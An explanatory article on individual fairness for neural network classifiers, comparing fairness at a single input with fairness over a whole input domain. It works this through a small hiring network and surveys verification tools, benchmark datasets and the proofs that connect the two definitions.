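# Individual fairness for neural network classifiers: at one input and over a whole input domain

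## Individual fairness and how a neural network classifies people

Individual fairness requires that two people who are alike in the respects that matter for an automated decision get the same decision. Machine learning researchers apply this requirement to classifiers, programs that take a description of a person and return a class, such as "grant the loan" or "refuse the loan". Some classifiers are neural networks, which learn from past records instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. If those records contain discrimination, the network may reproduce it. The usual concern is with sensitive features, such as gender, race or age, which should not change the decision. Many papers call these "protected attributes".

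*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) illustrates the problem with a very small hiring network. It has three inputs: an interview score from 1 to 5, years of experience from 0 to 5, and gender, with 0 for female and 1 for male. An output above 0 means "hire". For a female applicant with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience, the output is 0.12, so she is hired. Changing only the gender to male lowers the output to −0.48, and the applicant is rejected.

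The network is fair at an input if its decision stays the same whatever gender the form records. For this applicant the decision changes, so the network is unfair at this input. The network is fair on its whole domain, meaning every input that the claim of fairness covers, if there is no combination of interview score and experience at which gender changes the decision. This applicant is a counterexample, so the network is also unfair on its domain. It can still be fair at other inputs. An applicant with an interview score of 5 and five years of experience gets 2.2 as a woman and 1.6 as a man, and so gets the job either way.

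It is also fair at an interview score of 1 with five years of experience, where it rejects both women and men. So a woman with three years of experience gets the job, but a woman with five years and the same interview score does not. That would be a strange hiring policy, but it does not violate individual fairness in this sense, which compares each applicant only with the same applicant under another gender.

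### Similar people, similar outcomes

The idea in its modern form comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their principle is that a classifier should treat similar people similarly, and they turn it into mathematics with two distances. The distance d(u, v) measures how different two people u and v are for the task at hand. For a loan, it might be small when both are about equally likely to repay. The distance D measures how different two outcomes are. Their classifier M is randomised: it assigns each person a set of probabilities over the outcomes. The requirement is that, for every pair of people,

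D(M(u), M(v)) ≤ d(u, v).

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It means that two people's outcomes can't be further apart than the people are. With only two outcomes, and with the standard statistical distance as D, the left-hand side is the difference between the two people's chances of getting the loan. If two applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has a 70% chance, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. Randomisation matters because a strict yes-or-no rule has a cutoff, and two nearly identical applicants may fall on opposite sides of it.

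Many classifiers can satisfy the condition. For example, a lender who gives everybody the same odds satisfies it whatever d is. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat the condition as a constraint. The lender assigns a loss to each outcome for each person, then finds the classifier with the lowest expected loss that satisfies the condition by solving a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

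Nearly everything then depends on the distance d. Dwork and colleagues want it to be public and open to revision, and they imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it. They concede that justifying access to such a distance is among the most challenging parts of their framework. Later writers agree. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) points out that people who count as similar in one context may not in another. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) adds that a realistic distance will often not be a simple function of the features the classifier has, since two borrowers, for example, may be alike because of circumstances that the data does not record.

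### From "similar" to "identical except in sensitive features"

Researchers who wanted to test software needed a definition they could apply without first settling that argument. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) counts two people as similar only if they differ in nothing but the chosen characteristics. Software is then fair with respect to race if any two people who differ only in race get the same output. A tester can check a pair by running the program on both people and comparing the outputs, without needing an expert to design a distance or knowing the right decision for either person. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) uses the same definition in proofs about neural networks, and *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) trains networks to satisfy it.

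The narrower notion is a special case of the Lipschitz condition. Let d be 0 for two people who differ only in sensitive features, and 1 for every other pair. Dwork and colleagues explicitly allow different people to be at distance 0. An ordinary network is not randomised, so the statistical distance between two of its decisions is 0 if the classes agree and 1 if they do not. The Lipschitz condition therefore holds exactly when people who differ only in sensitive features get the same class, and it places no constraint on other pairs. In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, Benussi, Patane and colleagues describe a related construction in which each feature has a weight in the distance and the sensitive features have weight zero.

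Two applicants who differ by a single year of experience do not count as similar, however alike a recruiter would find them, unless the definition adds a tolerance for small differences. A network can also satisfy the definition while relying on a proxy, a non-sensitive feature that carries information about a sensitive one, as a zip code can for ethnicity. For that reason, *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls the notion too permissive. The definition seems most useful as a minimum requirement. A violating pair, meaning two inputs that count as similar but are classified differently, is hard to defend when the only difference is gender, but the absence of such pairs is only weak evidence that a network is fair.

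Group fairness instead compares the rates at which groups receive an outcome. In an example from Galhotra and colleagues, a bank's software grants loans to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The rates are equal, so the software satisfies group fairness, but a green applicant with large savings could be denied the loan if they were purple.

Galhotra and colleagues found this with real data too, in a decision tree (a simpler kind of classifier) trained on census data with a method meant to prevent gender discrimination. The rates for women and men differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing only the gender reversed the output for 11.27% of the inputs. A classifier can also be fair to individuals but not to groups. Software that reads only income and savings never reacts to age, but it will approve older applicants at a higher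 rate if they tend to have more of both. Biswas and Rajan describe group fairness as an average-case property and individual fairness as a worst-case one, which is why a good average doesn't rule out a violating pair.

### From features to a class

We write s for a person's sensitive values and x for all the others. A classifier is a function f that takes an input (x, s), also called a sample, and returns a class. In the hiring network, x consists of the interview score x₁ and the years of experience x₂, and s is gender.

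A neural network computes this function in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. In this literature the activation function is usually ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so the same input always produces the same output.

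The hiring network has two neurons between input and output, and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + 1.2x₂ + 0.5s)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.7s)

score = 0.2h₁ − h₂

For the applicant with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience, the arithmetic runs as follows.

| | s = 0 (female) | s = 1 (male) |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 + 3.6 = 5.6 | 2 + 3.6 + 0.5 = 6.1 |
| h₂ | −0.2 + 1.2 = 1.0 | −0.2 + 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.7 |
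| Score | 1.12 − 1.0 = 0.12 | 1.22 − 1.7 = −0.48 |
| Class | hire | refuse |

Being male adds 0.1 to the score through h₁ and subtracts 0.7 through h₂, and the net loss of 0.6 is the gap between the two columns. In another part of the domain, the same weights put men slightly ahead. For an applicant with an interview score of 5 and no experience, the sum inside h₂ is negative for both genders (−1 and −0.3), so ReLU sets h₂ to 0 and only the effect through h₁ remains. That applicant scores 2.0 as a woman and 2.1 as a man.

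A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as the same neurons stay switched on, the score is a weighted sum of the features. When a neuron switches on or off, the score becomes a different weighted sum, so the effect of gender may differ from one applicant to the next.

The hiring network applies a threshold of 0 to the score, classifying an applicant as "hire" if the score is above 0 and "refuse" otherwise. Many two-class networks first pass the score through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Since the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, applying a threshold of 0.5 to the sigmoid's output gives the same classes as applying a threshold of 0 to the original score. A network can also have one output score for each class, in which case it chooses the class with the largest score. The softmax function, which often comes last in such networks, converts the scores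 into proportions that add up to 1 but does not change their order.

The narrower notion of fairness concerns only the class. The applicant with top marks and five years of experience also loses 0.6 by being male, but 2.2 and 1.6 are both above the threshold, so there is no violation. Benussi and colleagues instead limit how much the network's numerical output may change.

### Domains, verifiers and datasets

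In most of this work the domain is a box, meaning that each feature has a lowest and a highest value and the domain contains every combination of values within those ranges. The hiring network's domain has 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 inputs, or 30 pairs that differ only in gender. Biswas and Rajan take their ranges from the training data; weekly working hours in the census data, for instance, run from 1 to 100. A box may include combinations that no actual applicant has, and a claim about the domain covers those too. The number of inputs also grows quickly with the number of features. A person can check the 30 hiring pairs by hand, but Kim and colleagues put the domain of one credit-risk network at more than 435 trillion individuals.

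For domains of that size researchers use a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property for all inputs in a domain or to find a violating pair. It works from the network's weights and can rule out violations across a whole region without running the network on each input in it. There are three possible outcomes:

- Certified: the verifier has a proof that the domain contains no violating pair.
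- Falsified: it has found at least one violating pair, which anyone can confirm by running the network twice. This would be the result for the hiring network.
- Undecided: it has neither, often because time ran out. The network may be fair or unfair.

Papers label their results differently. Biswas and Rajan's tool encodes the search for a violating pair as a logical formula, so SAT (satisfiable) means that such a pair exists and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) certifies that none does. Kim and colleagues use "falsified" only for a region in which every pair violates fairness, which is a far stronger finding than a single violating pair.

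Experiments in this field return again and again to a handful of public datasets. Zhang and Sun use all six of the following.

| Dataset | Records | What the classifier predicts | Usual sensitive features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (also Census) | 32,561 | Whether a person in US census data earns over $50,000 | Gender, race, age |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Whether a borrower is a good or bad credit risk | Age, gender |
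| Bank Marketing | 45,000 | Whether a client of a Portuguese bank will take out a term deposit | Age |
| Compas | 6,172 | Whether a defendant will reoffend | Race |
| Law School | 22,408 | Whether a law student will pass the bar exam | Gender |
| Health | 218,415 | Patient mortality, from insurance claims | Gender |

The way a dataset encodes a sensitive feature limits what a fairness result can mean. Kim and colleagues reduce age to two values in German Credit and Bank Marketing, and race to white and non-white in Compas, so "fair for every value of s" covers only two values in those cases. German Credit has no separate column for gender. It combines sex with personal status in entries such as "male, single" and "female, divorced/separated/married", so switching between these two changes marital status as well as gender.

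## The two definitions: fair at one input and fair on a whole domain

Zhang and Sun define individual fairness twice, once for a single input and once for a domain. Let X be the set of non-sensitive values the domain allows, and S the set of sensitive values. The domain X × S contains every pair of an x from X and an s from S. For the hiring network, X contains the 30 combinations of interview score and experience, and S contains 0 and 1.

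A classifier f is fair at the input (x, s₁) if and only if

f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for every s₂ in S other than s₁.

It is fair on the domain X × S if and only if

f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for every x in X and all s₁ and s₂ in S.

Both definitions use the same equation, but it has to hold for different sets of people. At an input, x and s₁ describe one person, and only s₂ varies. That takes one comparison in the hiring network, or four if the sensitive feature is a race column with five values. On the domain, x varies too, so the equation has to hold for all 30 combinations of interview score and experience. Zhang and Sun call fairness at an input "local" and fairness on the domain "global", and they mean the global kind unless they say otherwise.

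Two refusals satisfy the equation as well as two job offers do, so a network that refused everybody would be fair on any domain. Both definitions concern a network with particular weights and biases. Zhang and Sun call these θ and write the network as f|θ. Retraining changes θ, so a fairness result for the old network doesn't carry over to the new one.

### The 30 pairs of the hiring network

The hiring network is small enough to check completely. Each cell of the table gives the network's score for a woman and then for a man with the same interview score and experience. A network score above 0 means "hire". Bold marks the violating pairs.

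| Interview score | 0 years | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.40 / 0.00** | **0.44 / −0.16** | **0.28 / −0.32** | **0.12 / −0.48** | −0.04 / −0.64 | −0.20 / −0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 1.04 / 0.44 | 0.88 / 0.28 | 0.72 / 0.12 | **0.56 / −0.04** | **0.40 / −0.20** |
| 3 | 1.20 / 1.20 | 1.44 / 1.04 | 1.48 / 0.88 | 1.32 / 0.72 | 1.16 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.40 |
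| 4 | 1.60 / 1.70 | 1.84 / 1.64 | 2.08 / 1.48 | 1.92 / 1.32 | 1.76 / 1.16 | 1.60 / 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.00 / 2.10 | 2.24 / 2.24 | 2.48 / 2.08 | 2.52 / 1.92 | 2.36 / 1.76 | 2.20 / 1.60 |

The two classes agree in 24 pairs. Both applicants get the job in 22 of them, and neither does in the other two. In the remaining six pairs, the woman gets the job and the man doesn't. The network is unfair at both inputs in each of these six pairs, so it is unfair at 12 of the 60 inputs and fair at the other 48. Because it is unfair at some inputs, it is not fair on the domain.

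The violating pairs form a band across the table. Let x₁ again be the interview score and x₂ the years of experience. When the second neuron is switched on for both genders, the score simplifies to 0.6x₁ − 0.16x₂ for a woman and to 0.6 less than that for a man. A little algebra for the remaining cases shows that a pair violates fairness exactly when

0 < 0.6x₁ − 0.16x₂ ≤ 0.6.

When the interview score is 3 or more and experience is at most five years, the middle expression is at least 1, so the lower three rows contain no violations. If a company tested the network only on past applicants who scored 3 or more, it would get a test-set fairness rate of 100%.

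One of the six violations depends on how an output of exactly 0 is classified. The network outputs 0 for a man with an interview score of 1 and no experience. Kim and colleagues require an output above 0 for the positive class, so he doesn't get the job. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, assign the positive class to outputs of 0 or above, so he does get the job and only five violating pairs remain. The count would also be five under the logical formula that Biswas and Rajan use, because it requires one output below 0 and the other above 0.

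In standard 64-bit arithmetic, rounding changes the result. The sum inside the second neuron, −0.2 + 0.7, comes out very slightly below 0.5, so the man's score is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0, and he gets the job. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) warn in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* that a proof applies to the network as the verifier encodes it, and not automatically to every floating-point detail of the software that runs it. Exact ties are probably rare in trained networks, whose weights are seldom round numbers, but a precise claim of fairness still has to specify how ties are decided.

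### Comparing classes instead of scores

If the equation f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) compared scores instead of classes, the hiring network would have many more violations. The network gives the woman and the man the same score in only two of the 30 pairs, at an interview score of 3 with no experience and at an interview score of 5 with one year of experience, so the other 28 pairs would be violations.

Some researchers do compare scores, but allow a gap. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, call a network fair if, for every x and every two sensitive values, its outputs differ by at most a threshold ε. They apply this to outputs between 0 and 1, but the hiring network's raw scores can illustrate the effect. With ε = 0.5, 21 pairs would fail, including 16 in which both applicants get the same decision. The pair with an interview score of 1 and no experience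 would pass because its gap is 0.4, even though the woman gets the job and the man doesn't. With ε = 0.6, every pair would pass, including all six in which gender changes the decision.

So neither comparing scores nor comparing classes is always the stricter test. Comparing scores makes sense if somebody uses the score itself, for example to rank applicants or set an interest rate. It can also reveal more when a sensitive feature has many values. In one network trained on the Adult census data, with 90 combinations of sensitive values, Akash and colleagues found otherwise identical people whose outputs fell into as many as 19 distinct groups. Comparing classes in a two-class network can find at most two. But if applicants are only told "hire" or "refuse", it is natural to compare classes.

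### Other wordings of the same definitions

Kim and colleagues use x for all of a person's features, including the sensitive ones, and consider one sensitive feature at a time. They call f fair for x if f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ that differs from x only in that feature, and fair for the input domain if this holds for every x. With a single sensitive feature, these definitions are the same as Zhang and Sun's.

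With several sensitive features, the two wordings can give different results at a single input. Suppose a network receives gender and race, each with two values, and refuses only non-white men. For a white woman, changing only gender or only race leaves the class at "hire", so the network is fair at her input with respect to each feature separately. Changing both gives "refuse". Zhang and Sun would merge the two features into one composite feature with four values, which makes the network unfair at her input. On a domain that contains all four combinations, the two wordings agree. Changing both features amounts to changing one and then the other, so if no single change alters the class anywhere in the domain, no combination of changes does either.

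Biswas and Rajan define a network as individually fair over a domain if the domain contains no pair (x, x′) in which the non-sensitive features are equal, at least one sensitive feature differs, and the classes differ. This is logically equivalent to Zhang and Sun's formula, but it turns fairness into a search for such a pair. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, calls this search "auditing" and reserves "verification" for trying to prove that no such pair exists.

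Papers on testing often define the failure instead of the property. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) defines a "discriminatory sample" by three conditions. *MAFT* (2024) uses the same three conditions to define an "individual discriminatory instance", and adds that each member of the pair is such an instance. The vocabulary varies a good deal between papers.

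| Term in the literature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Discriminatory sample, individual discriminatory instance | An input at which the classifier is not fair |
| Discriminatory sample pair, individual bias instance, unfairness witness, counterexample | A violating pair |
| Causal fairness, dependency fairness | Names that Kim and colleagues relate to the version in which only sensitive features change |

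"Individual fairness" can also mean different things. *NNV3* (2026) uses "counterfactual fairness" when only the sensitive feature changes, and "individual fairness" when the other features can also vary slightly. On Adult, it certified counterfactual fairness for two networks on between 87% and 89% of the samples. Each certificate covers only one sample, so these results don't establish fairness over the whole domain.

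### Choosing the sensitive features

The user decides which features belong in s. Suppose the employer worries that years of experience are a stand-in for age and moves them into s, next to gender, leaving only the interview score in x. Everybody with an interview score of 3 or more still gets the job, but among people who score 1 or 2 the decision now depends on sensitive features. The network becomes unfair at all 24 of those inputs instead of 12, even though its weights are the same.

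It is less obvious how to treat features that logically depend on a sensitive one. *FairLay-ML* (2024) gives an example from Adult of a Black man who works 80 hours a week as a cleaner and whose relationship status is "husband". The classifier predicts an income above $50,000. Changing only his sex to female moves the prediction below $50,000, but the altered record describes a female husband. When the relationship status is also changed to "wife", the prediction returns to above $50,000, so *FairLay-ML* treats the apparent violation as a false positive.

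In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) build this adjustment into the definition. They change a sensitive feature, update any non-sensitive features that depend on it, and then compare the classes. This can add violations as well as remove them. One of their examples is a hiring program that uses an applicant's college rank and years of experience but not ethnicity. It can't have a violating pair under Zhang and Sun's definition, because changing ethnicity alone doesn't change anything the program uses. But in the accompanying model of the population, belonging to one ethnic group raises the college rank number by 5, and a high number counts against an applicant. When Akash and colleagues change ethnicity and adjust the rank to match, the decision flips for 2,250 of 30,000 simulated applicants.

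The adjusted definition therefore catches some discrimination through proxies, which the simpler one misses, but someone has to decide which features depend on the sensitive one and by how much. That is easy for "husband" and "wife", but college rank requires a causal model that people may well dispute. Much of the appeal of holding x fixed was that it avoided such disputes.

### Setting the limits of the domain

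A claim of fairness on a domain covers only the inputs in that domain. Kim and colleagues stipulate the input ranges for the hiring network. For real datasets, Zhang and Sun recommend using domain knowledge to set them. Biswas and Rajan take the ranges from the training data, which is convenient, but future applicants may fall outside them.

In the hiring network, the upper limit on experience affects which pairs violate fairness. With a limit of five years, no applicant with an interview score of 3 belongs to a violating pair. Raising the limit to ten years increases the number of violating pairs from six to 11, and three of the new pairs have an interview score of 3. For example, with that score and eight years of experience, a woman gets 0.52 and a man gets −0.08. A certificate for applicants with interview scores of 3 or more would be correct for the original range and false for the longer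 one.

Wide ranges have the opposite problem, because they let in people who are unlikely to exist. For an Adult network, Biswas and Rajan report a violating pair of 89-year-olds who each work 59 hours a week. Adult also records schooling twice, as a category and as a number, and a box allows the two to contradict each other. A developer may reasonably care less about such a pair than about one more typical of the data, but either pair makes the claim "fair on this domain" false.

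The user must also decide whether features take whole or real values. Suppose interviewers in the hiring example may award fractions of a point and applicants may report parts of a year. An interview score of 1.5 with two years of experience then gives 0.58 for a woman and −0.02 for a man, a violating pair that doesn't exist in the original table. The share of the domain that violates fairness also changes, from 20% of whole-number pairs to about 15.6% of the area of the continuous domain, which is the band 0 < 0.6x₁ − 0.16x₂ ≤ 0.6. A proof for all real values also covers the whole numbers among them. But a violation found among real values may include an impossible value, such as 2.7 children, so it must be checked if the form accepts only whole numbers.

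Huang and colleagues list further constraints that a verifier needs. Each categorical feature must be limited to a fixed set of values. Many networks use one-hot encoding, which represents a category such as occupation as a row of 0s and 1s with one position for each occupation. Exactly one position must contain a 1. Without that constraint, the verifier may return an applicant with two occupations or none. If the software rescales features before they enter the network, their limits must be rescaled in the same way.

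Both members of a pair must also be valid inputs, so another way to deal with the female husband is to exclude such records from the domain. The man in the *FairLay-ML* example then has no counterpart, and the network counts as fair at his input because there is nothing to compare him with. This avoids the false alarm but leaves the network's treatment of him untested, whereas changing "husband" to "wife" keeps him in the test.

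### Targeted fairness

Sometimes a developer wants to know about one part of the population. Biswas and Rajan call this targeted fairness. A target is a set of extra linear constraints on the inputs, which they write as a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each feature i:

lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ.

A network satisfies targeted fairness if it is fair at every valid input within specified limits. This is the domain definition applied to a smaller domain. For example, a lender might want to check loan decisions for people who have at least a high-school education, work more than 50 hours a week and have a job in sales.

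For the hiring network, the target "interview score of at least 3" contains 18 pairs and no violations. The target "interview score of at least 2 and at most three years of experience" contains 16 pairs and also no violations. The target "interview score of 1" contains six pairs, four of which are violations. A developer learns much more about where the network is unfair from these three results than from the single verdict that it is unfair on its domain.

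Most networks still had violating pairs when the target was narrower. Biswas and Rajan ran two targeted queries for each of their three datasets, on 25 networks in total. One query covered people with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate. They found violating pairs in 21 networks with one set of queries and in 22 with the other, and the remaining networks stayed undecided. But the violations could be confined to small areas. For one German Credit network, the tool divided a target into pieces and checked 11,067 of them. It certified 10,971 and found violating pairs in the other 96.

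The freedom to choose a target also lets people make misleading claims. Someone who knows where the violations are can set limits that exclude them, as "interview score of at least 3" does for the hiring network, and then truthfully report a proof of fairness. Readers of such a proof need to see the limits and the reason for choosing them. Here the employer would have to explain why the claim excludes people with interview scores of 1 and 2, whom the network sometimes hires.

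## How the two definitions relate

Both definitions come down to one set of non-sensitive values. Let U be the set of all x at which some change of s changes the class:

U = {x in X : f(x, s₁) ≠ f(x, s₂) for some s₁ and s₂ in S}.

For the hiring network, U contains six combinations of interview score and experience, one for each violating pair.

A classifier is fair at the input (x, s₁) exactly when x is outside U. If x is outside U, all sensitive values give the same class at x, so the classifier is fair at (x, s₁). Conversely, if the classifier is fair at (x, s₁), every other sensitive value gives the class f(x, s₁). All sensitive values then give the same class at x, so x is outside U.

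It follows that fairness at an input depends only on x. Suppose a classifier would grant a loan to an applicant of any of four races but refuse it to an otherwise identical applicant of a fifth. The classifier is then unfair at all five inputs, including the four that get the loan. A tester can also compare every sensitive value with a single reference value. For Akash and colleagues' Adult network with 90 combinations of sensitive values, this takes 89 comparisons at each x, whereas comparing every pair would take 4,005.

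U is the set of x values that occur in violating pairs, so a classifier is fair on the domain exactly when U is empty.

### From the domain to single inputs, and back

If U is empty, every x is outside it, so a classifier that is fair on the domain is fair at every input in the domain. Its test-set fairness rate is therefore 100% on any dataset whose records all lie in the domain.

The converse needs a test at every x. One input for each x is enough: testing the hiring network at its 30 female inputs would cover the whole domain, because each test includes the man with the same x. But if the test leaves out even one x, the conclusion no longer follows. Suppose it leaves out applicants with interview score a and b years of experience, and consider this network:

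score = ReLU(s − |x₁ − a| − |x₂ − b|).

With whole-number features, only a man with those two values scores above 0, so only he gets the job. The network is fair at the other 58 inputs, so it passes the test with a rate of 100%, but it is not fair on the domain. ReLU neurons can compute this score, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The same construction works for any a and b, so a test that skips even one x cannot prove fairness on the domain without information beyond the classes, such as the network's weights. A random sample can at best give a statistical bound on the size of U.

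That network is artificial, but trained networks can also look fair on the data and be unfair elsewhere. In *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019) removed all effect of age from the German Credit training data by keeping only the largest age group and copying its records for every other age group. Records that differed only in age therefore had the same credit rating. Every network they trained on these data was still unfair somewhere. For credit requests above 1,000 euros, the inputs at which age changed the class made up between 2.21% and 14.96% of the whole input space. The labels constrain a network only near the training records, and even there it may not fit them exactly.

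Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, measured the gap on the Adult dataset, using a version of fairness that also allows small differences in numerical features. For two of the five tolerances they tried, their verifier found no violation around any training record, but over the whole domain it could certify only 65.98% and 57.39% of the regions. These percentages are not shares of people, because a single violating pair makes a region fail. They do show that a model with no violations found around the training data can still have violations elsewhere. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) concludes that a certificate for one individual does not prove that the model will treat unseen individuals fairly after deployment.

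### The class as a function of x alone

Fairness on the domain has another description, which is often easier to work with. A classifier f is fair on X × S if and only if there is a function g such that

f(x, s) = g(x) for every x in X and every s in S.

If such a g exists, changing s cannot change the class, because g does not depend on s. Conversely, if f is fair on the domain, we can choose any sensitive value s₀ and define g(x) = f(x, s₀). Fairness then gives f(x, s) = f(x, s₀) = g(x) for every s.

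For the hiring network, choosing s₀ = 0 gives the decisions for women and s₀ = 1 gives the decisions for men. These decisions differ at the six members of U, so no single g matches both. On the smaller domain of interview scores of 3 or more, g(x) = "hire" matches the decisions for everyone.

The function g describes the network's decisions, not how it computes them. In the hiring network, gender changes the internal values even at interview scores of 3 or more, where it doesn't change the decision. Zhang and Sun prove that a network is fair if no neuron's value in the last hidden layer ever changes with s, since the output neuron then receives the same numbers for every sensitive value. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the high-scoring applicants show. A classifier that never receives s has the form g(x), although g may still rely on proxies for s.

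Urban and colleagues give an equivalent test in terms of regions. For each class, they take the inputs that receive it and drop the sensitive features. The classifier is fair exactly when the resulting sets of x do not overlap. In their example, a lender refuses applicants over 60 who request more than 10,000 and approves everybody else. Once age is dropped, the refusals cover all amounts above 10,000 and the approvals cover every amount, so the overlap, U, is all amounts above 10,000. For the hiring network, 28 combinations of interview score and experience lead to "hire" for at least one gender, and eight lead to "refuse" for at least one. These add up to 36, but there are only 30 combinations, so six are in both sets.

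This description does not require g to be accurate. Zhang and Sun make a network constant, and therefore fair, by setting all its weights to 0. They also drew tiny random weights for networks on six datasets and proved all six networks fair with Biswas and Rajan's tool. Accuracy ranged from 55.6% on Compas to 75.55% on German Credit. The Adult network reached 75.4%, about the same as always predicting an income of $50,000 or less, since about three quarters of the people in Adult earn that much or less.

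For this reason, Khedr and Shoukry report how often a network gives the positive class, alongside its fairness. When they trained a network on Adult for fairness with exact equality, the rate fell only from 20.8% to 18.1%, so the network had not become constant. On Law School, with small differences allowed, it fell from 21.5% to 9.1%, which is large enough to warrant a closer look.

Accuracy and fairness can also conflict. If a dataset contains two people with the same x, different sensitive values and different labels, any function g(x) must misclassify at least one of them. If those labels reflect past discrimination, the lost accuracy is not a reason to reject the fair classifier.

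### Adding up proofs for separate regions

A verifier can divide a large domain and work on one part at a time. Let X₁, …, Xₘ be regions that together cover X. If the classifier is fair on each Xᵢ × S, then it is fair on X × S. This is because the two members of any violating pair would have the same x, which lies in some Xᵢ. Since Xᵢ × S includes every value of s, it would contain both members, contradicting the classifier's fairness there.

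The regions may overlap, and different computers can check them in any order. Proving fairness on the whole domain requires a certificate for every region. One violating pair shows that the domain is unfair, but the certificates for other regions remain valid. For the hiring network, Kim and colleagues certify interview scores of 4 and 5 together, which covers 12 pairs, and then a score of 3, which covers six more. Together, the two certificates prove fairness for all 18 pairs with a score of 3 or more.

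The argument fails if the regions separate people with the same x. Suppose we divide the hiring domain into women and men. Neither region contains two people who differ in gender, so neither contains a violating pair. A verifier would therefore certify both regions, even though the full domain has six violating pairs.

It is also not enough for each region to contain every sensitive value. One region could contain women with interview scores of 1 or 2 and men with scores of 3 to 5, and the other region everybody else. Both regions contain women and men, but neither contains a woman and a man with the same x. Urban and colleagues state only this weaker condition, so this example is a counterexample to their lemma as written. Their program avoids the problem because it splits the domain only along non-sensitive features.

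### Several sensitive features

Changing sensitive features one at a time can miss unfairness that changing them together reveals, as with the network that refused only non-white men. Suppose gender and race each take the values 1 and 2, and at some fixed x a classifier gives the positive class only when both are 2. The table shows which tests find unfairness at each of the four inputs.

| Gender, race | Class | Changing only gender | Changing only race | Changing either or both |
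|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | negative | fair | fair | unfair |
| 1, 2 | negative | unfair | fair | unfair |
| 2, 1 | negative | fair | unfair | unfair |
| 2, 2 | positive | unfair | unfair | unfair |

At (1, 1), the classifier passes both one-at-a-time tests but fails the joint test. A classifier that passes the joint test must also pass both one-at-a-time tests, because the joint test includes every change to one feature alone. Similarly, Galhotra and colleagues prove that adding a feature to the sensitive set can raise but never lower the share of inputs at which changing sensitive features alters the output. Here the share is 50% for gender, 50% for race and 100% for the two together.

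The difference grows with the number of features. If a classifier has five two-valued features and assigns the positive class to only one of the 32 combinations, changing one feature at a time reveals unfairness at six inputs (the positive one and the five that differ from it in one feature), while the joint test reveals it at all 32.

The two kinds of test nevertheless agree on whether the classifier is fair over a full product domain, which contains every combination of sensitive values at every x. If a joint change alters the class, at least one of the single changes that make it up must also alter the class, though perhaps at a different input. In the table, the change from (1, 1) to (2, 2) can be made in two steps through (2, 1), and the class changes at the step that changes race.

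This is useful because Kim and colleagues' method checks one sensitive feature at a time. If it certifies a network over the full domain for gender and for race separately, no combination of gender and race can change the class.

The argument can fail when some combinations are missing from the domain. Suppose a developer treats sex and relationship status as sensitive and excludes female husbands and male wives as invalid records. Turning a husband into a wife then requires changing both features at once, because changing either one alone produces an excluded record. A classifier could therefore treat husbands and wives differently and still pass both one-at-a-time tests. The composite feature that Zhang and Sun suggest solves this if its values are the valid combinations, because the test then compares a male husband directly with a female wife.

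### More than two classes

The definitions and proofs so far apply to any number of classes. With K classes, U still contains every x at which the class depends on s, and a fair classifier still has the form g(x), where g takes up to K values.

Urban and colleagues show that a verifier can also check each class separately. For each class c, it checks whether changing s can move a person into or out of c. The classifier is fair exactly when this cannot happen for any class. If changing s moves a person from c to another class c′, the checks for both classes detect the violation, so it is enough to check all classes but one.

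Merging classes is riskier. Urban and colleagues trained networks on Compas data to classify defendants as high, medium or low risk. A test that only distinguished "high" from "not high" would miss a defendant whose classification changed from medium to low when only their race was changed. A certificate for the merged classes would therefore not guarantee fairness in a court that treats medium-risk and low-risk defendants differently.

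### The share of unfair inputs

An intermediate question, between fairness at one input and fairness on the whole domain, is how much of the domain is unfair. This is the share of X that lies in U under a stated measure, a rule that assigns a weight to each part of X. If every combination counts equally, U is 6/30 = 20% of the hiring network's domain. Counting inputs gives the same share, 12/60, because each x comes with one woman and one man.

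Galhotra and colleagues call this share the "causal discrimination score". They also apply it to part of the domain, such as the people who are likely to become a bank's customers. The test-set fairness rate can be defined in the same way, as 100% minus the share of test-set records whose x is in U.

The choice of measure can greatly change the result. In the hiring network, U contains half of the combinations with an interview score of 1 or 2 and no others. If applicants with those scores are spread evenly over those combinations and make up 10% of all applicants, the share of applicants in U is 5%. If they make up 80%, the share is 40%.

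Readers also need to know which inputs a percentage is calculated over. In the German Credit experiment on data without age bias, Urban and colleagues found a median unfair share of 0.19% for requests of up to 1,000 euros and 6.72% for larger ones. Both figures are shares of the entire input space, of which the small requests make up 4%. Measured within each group, the unfair shares are 4.75% and 7%, so the groups differ far less than they first appear to.

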